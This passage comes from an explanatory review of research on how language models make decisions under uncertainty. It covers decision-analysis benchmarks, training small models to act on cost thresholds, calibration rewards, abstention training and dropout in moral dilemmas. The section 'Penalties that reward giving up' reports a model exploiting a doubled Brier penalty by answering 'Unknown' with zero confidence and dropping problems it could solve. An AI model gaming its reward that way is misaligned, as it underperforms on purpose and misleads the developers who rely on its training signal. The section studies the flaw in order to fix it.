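The program picks avocados, but a mistake in any of the first three steps could make that the wrong choice:

- If the model overlooked a 25% chance of an export ban that would make avocados worthless, their true expected utility is 57, and the choice has a regret of 10.
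- If the true chance of drought is 50%, avocados are worth 60 and pears 65, for a regret of 5.
- If the model forgot the cost of watering, and avocados are worth only 85 in a normal year, their expected utility is 65.5, for a regret of 1.5.

The arithmetic is correct every time, so checking it would reveal none of these errors. The method's advantage is that the farmer can read the list of unknowns, the probabilities and the utilities, and may spot the mistake there.

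DeLLMa also treats the factors as independent, which can distort the result even if each forecast is right. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a drought, which would halve the harvest and double the price. The farmer's income is the same either way. If DeLLMa treats harvest and price as independent, it multiplies an average harvest of 0.75 by an average price of 1.5 and overstates the income by 12.5%.

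Liu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 120 problems. In one, the model chose which fruit to plant, and the right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield the following year. In the other, it chose which stock to hold for December 2023. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used the same problems to test *DecisionFlow*, in which the model lists the attributes that matter for each option, scores their importance, drops the minor ones and picks the option with the highest total. The table shows how often each method chose the option that turned out best.

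| | Fruit, GPT-4 | Stocks, GPT-4 | Fruit, GPT-4o | Stocks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.5% | 27.5% | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| Reasoning in writing first | 38.3% | 23.3% | 56.7% | 24.2% |
| DeLLMa, using full rankings | 70.0% | 61.7% | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa, using only the top choice in each batch | 66.7% | 62.5% | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 64.7% |

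Random guessing would score about 30%, so GPT-4's direct answers were slightly worse than chance. Both methods helped GPT-4 greatly, but DeLLMa's gains did not carry over to the newer GPT-4o. With that model, DeLLMa did no better than chance on stocks, and on fruit it did worse than asking for a direct answer. Chen and colleagues took the GPT-4 results for DeLLMa from the original paper, so a difference in how the two teams ran the method could explain part of the drop.

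The tests are also much smaller than they look, because each set consists of every combination of two or more of the same seven options, with a single set of outcomes. The best stock appears in 63 of the 120 combinations, so a method that always picks it when available scores at least 52.5%. If the method also picks the second-best stock whenever the best is missing, it scores at least 78%. The gap between 27.5% and 62.5% may therefore result from a judgment about one or two stocks in one month. Scoring choices by what turned out best also measures luck along with skill.

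In a smaller version of the fruit test, Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities for all values. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. They interpret this as robustness to poor forecasts, but it also means that the probabilities contributed little. The improvement probably came mainly from making the model compare specific scenarios. The model agreed with the human annotators, who also wrote the paper, in 70.4% of comparisons. The annotators agreed with one another in 77.5%.

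DecisionFlow leaves more of the calculation to the model, which creates another source of error. In one example, the model correctly scored two strategies at 1.26 and 1.17, then chose the one with the lower score. A program that picks the highest number would have avoided this mistake. Three annotators checked 80 cases and found that the model was least reliable at scoring and filtering the attributes. Better models helped most in these later steps. On a medical test, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o for every step after extracting the information raised accuracy from 68.4% to 76.5%. Using GPT-4o for the extraction as well raised it only to 79.3%.

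### Training models to act on their own estimates

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues trained small models to apply the decision threshold themselves. Many organizations need small models because they must keep data on their own computers or limit the cost of each request.

The researchers wrote 200 cases from public datasets in 20 domains, including loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. They presented each case with five pairs of costs, whose thresholds range from 0.091 to 0.909, and in eight wordings. One wording frames the decision as insurance against the event, another frames it as a bet on the event, and a third gives only the ratio of the two costs. They collected two answers per prompt, for a total of 200 × 5 × 8 × 2 = 16,000 decisions.

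They measured two failures separately. Belief distortion is how far the model's probability moves when the prompt adds costs. Decision error is the share of actions that contradict the probability in the same response. In the first section's example, a model lowers its estimate of the student's risk from 30% to 8% when the prompt adds costs, and holds back. This is a large belief distortion but not a decision error, because 8% is below the threshold for acting. If the model keeps its estimate at 30% and still holds back, it makes a decision error without any belief distortion.

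Because the researchers compare one answer with the average of five earlier ones, even an undistorted belief would differ by about

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5),

where σ_C and σ_A are the standard deviations of single answers with and without costs. If both are 10 points, the expected difference is 8.7 points. The researchers subtract this noise by squares, so an observed difference of 20 points would leave an excess of √(20² − 8.7²), or about 18 points.

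The study tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted their stated probabilities. Larger models were hardly better. Adding costs to the prompt also moved the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than chance would explain.

Yamin and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning. The target response gave the model's own average probability from the prompts without costs and the action that this probability and the costs imply. Some versions learned to give only these two items, and others to write out the calculation first.

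Training for direct answers reduced the excess distortion to between 2 and 12 points and lowered the decision error for every model. To test whether the models had learned the rule or only the format, the researchers left five domains and some wordings out of training. For five of the six models, the decision error was at most 3 points higher in new domains than in familiar ones. The error rose more with new wordings, and most when training had included no wording with a similar payoff structure. For example, a model trained on examples about insurance and interventions might have to choose between a sure payment and an uncertain one. In such cases, 16% to 43% of actions still contradicted the stated probability.

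Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. New wordings added at most 2 points of distortion, but new domains doubled or tripled it. A test that changes only the domain or only the wording would therefore miss one of the two weaknesses.

Models trained to write out the calculation usually made the most coherent decisions. With familiar wordings, the three strongest had decision error rates below 2%. Without training, those same models had error rates of 5% to 8% when a prompt asked them to reason first. With unfamiliar payoff structures, three of the six models did worse after training than they had with the prompt. An operator should therefore try the prompt before paying for training.

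### When one of the costs is missing

In the missing-cost test from the first section, irrelevant sentences replaced one or both costs in half the prompts. The model had to identify what was missing, or report that both costs were present and choose an action. Without training or reasoning, the models identified the situation correctly 11% to 43% of the time, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that both costs were present. Training the models to answer directly raised accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

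The trained models were less good at the decision itself. When both costs were present, 12% to 27% of their actions contradicted their stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models. The first reports a probability and checks for missing costs. If a cost is missing, it names that cost and stops. Otherwise, it passes the case to a second model, trained only to make decisions with complete information and to write out the calculation.

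For five of the six base models, the combined system correctly handled 88% to 99% of cases, meaning that it identified the situation and, when both costs were present, chose an action that fitted its stated probability. The first model alone scored 78% to 94%. For the sixth, the smallest Gemma model, the combined system scored up to two points lower than the single model. These percentages somewhat overstate the quality of the decisions, because half the cases required no decision. If the second model chooses an action that doesn't fit its stated probability in 10% of the cases it should decide, the overall score falls by only about 5 points.

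The test for missing costs also has a loophole. In all eight wordings, the sentence about needless action begins "If the event does not occur", and the sentence about a missed case begins "If the event occurs". None of the replacement sentences contains either phrase. A program that only searched for these two phrases would score 100%, much as the word "will" gave away the answers in Aggarwal's test of unpredictable questions. The trained models may have learned something more general, but showing this would require costs written in many different ways.

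The training optimizes only for coherence and never uses the true outcomes, so a model that badly underestimates a student's risk learns to keep that estimate and act on it. A developer would still need to check the probabilities against outcomes. The study covers only choices between two actions, mostly with short descriptions taken from data tables, and does not show that larger models would benefit.

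### Rewarding honest confidence

Other training methods try to improve the probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy scores do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

- correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
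- wrong answer: −q²

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, so reporting confidence honestly gives the highest expected reward. The table shows the expected reward for two questions.

| Stated confidence | True chance 60%, no penalty | True chance 60%, Brier penalty | True chance 20%, Brier penalty |
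|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.52 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right still has the highest expected reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several paragraphs of source text. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

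| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets, the error was still 0.21, which is large enough to mislead someone applying a threshold. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. When they trained on mathematics instead, the model's confidence was worse than the second model's estimates at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.67 versus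 0.78).

The reward mattered more than asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. A model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when the prompt asked for this analysis. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Penalties that reward giving up

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the size of the penalty matters. If the Brier penalty is doubled, honest confidence is still the best report, but the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At p = 30%, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

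A small Qwen model learned to exploit this. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, its accuracy on easy questions fell from 62.7% with a correctness reward to 53.0% with the doubled penalty, and on hard questions from 21.0% to 9.6%. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on even the easy questions fell from about half to almost zero. Accuracy did not collapse in this way with the ordinary Brier penalty. In some cases, the model trained with an exploitable reward answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user may want that when a correct answer is unlikely, but here the model also stopped solving problems that it could have solved.

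Tan and colleagues also tried a reward with the same formula as BAS, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. One model they trained with it was well calibrated on a large set of mathematics problems. But on the harder set where the doubled penalty had failed, its accuracy on easy problems was only 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward. Training can therefore go badly even when the reward, in theory, gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly.

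Later attempts to reward honest confidence have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps. The model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so the method might still work on that model. Confidence may have barely changed because the training compares several responses to the same question. If they all state about the same confidence, the comparison provides little signal for changing it.

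According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), confidence written as text tends to settle on a few values that are the same for right and wrong answers, even after training for calibration. The paper proposes training a separate numerical output instead. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written figure but also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. Both methods still need to be tested on new data. In *CalibraRL* (2026), which also rewards abstention, results on new datasets depended on both the training dataset and the test dataset.

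### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Even a model that reports its confidence accurately may ignore the penalty for a wrong answer. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, therefore directly trained the decision whether to answer. The prompt gives a confidence target t, such as 90%. The rewards follow the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, in which the model gets 0 for abstaining and loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

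An earlier method used this reward, but its models behaved the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the problem to a common step in the training. For each question, the training program compares a group of responses by subtracting the group's average reward from each one, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong and four abstain:

- At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. The average is −0.5, so the differences from it are −0.5 and +0.5.
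- At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The average is −4.5, so the differences are −4.5 and +4.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation (0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second) turns both sets of differences into −1 and +1. The model therefore gets the same signal whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty still affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

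The researchers removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. By the end, a correct answer at a 90% target earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9. The ratio stayed the same, so the best decision didn't change.

Across eight tests, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 19% of questions at a 10% target and 49% at a 90% target, while the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. This is a clear improvement on the models in RiskEval, which barely reacted to penalties, but 81% is still well short of the target. With the original penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, answers with 81% accuracy lose an average of 0.9 points each, so always abstaining would score higher.

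*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a similar limit for a separate model that selects which answers to release. The researchers trained this selector on TriviaQA with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Compared with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it still beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining. Training the answering model by reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 in He and colleagues' work.

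### Adding uncertainty in moral dilemmas

The methods described so far reward a model for being right, but a moral dilemma may have no agreed answer. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues tried making models less certain in such cases in *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026). They gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups differed in nine respects, such as number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally.

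The researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal connections. Developers normally use it only during training, but the researchers applied it while the models answered. It switched off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each part of the text influences the next step.

For each model, the researchers estimated how strongly each of the nine factors affected its choices, then measured the distance between these estimates and those from a large survey of people. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the survey results. The distance fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama 3.1 70B but rose from 0.958 to 1.066 for Qwen2.5-14B.

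Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their measurements fit this explanation poorly. They split uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each dilemma and how much the choice depends on the dilemma, and only the second rose clearly.

Suppose a model gives the first option a 90% probability in every dilemma. After a change, it gives the first option 90% in half the dilemmas and 10% in the other half. Total uncertainty rises from 0.47 to 1 bit because the model now picks each option equally often, but it is just as confident in each dilemma as before. Dropout may therefore have made the models' choices depend more on who was in danger, or weakened a bias toward one option, without making the models less confident in each dilemma.

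Closer agreement with the survey does not show that the decisions were better. The survey records people's average preferences, and a model can move closer to it by copying a preference between rich and poor pedestrians that nobody should build into a car. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether models should imitate human judgments in such cases. They also found that agreement sometimes worsened in some respects, such as age.

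In a blind check, three people judged 100 responses from Qwen3-1.7B, and their choices were closer to those of the version with dropout. Qwen3-1.7B improved the most in the main test, so the check is weak evidence about the other models. The check also measures agreement with people, not regret, which can't be calculated because the dilemmas specify no utilities.

Dropout also makes the choice partly random, so a model could choose differently in the same dilemma on another run. If a model is unsure which of two groups to save, a random choice does not reveal that uncertainty. The models in this experiment had to pick one of the two options and could not ask a human to decide.
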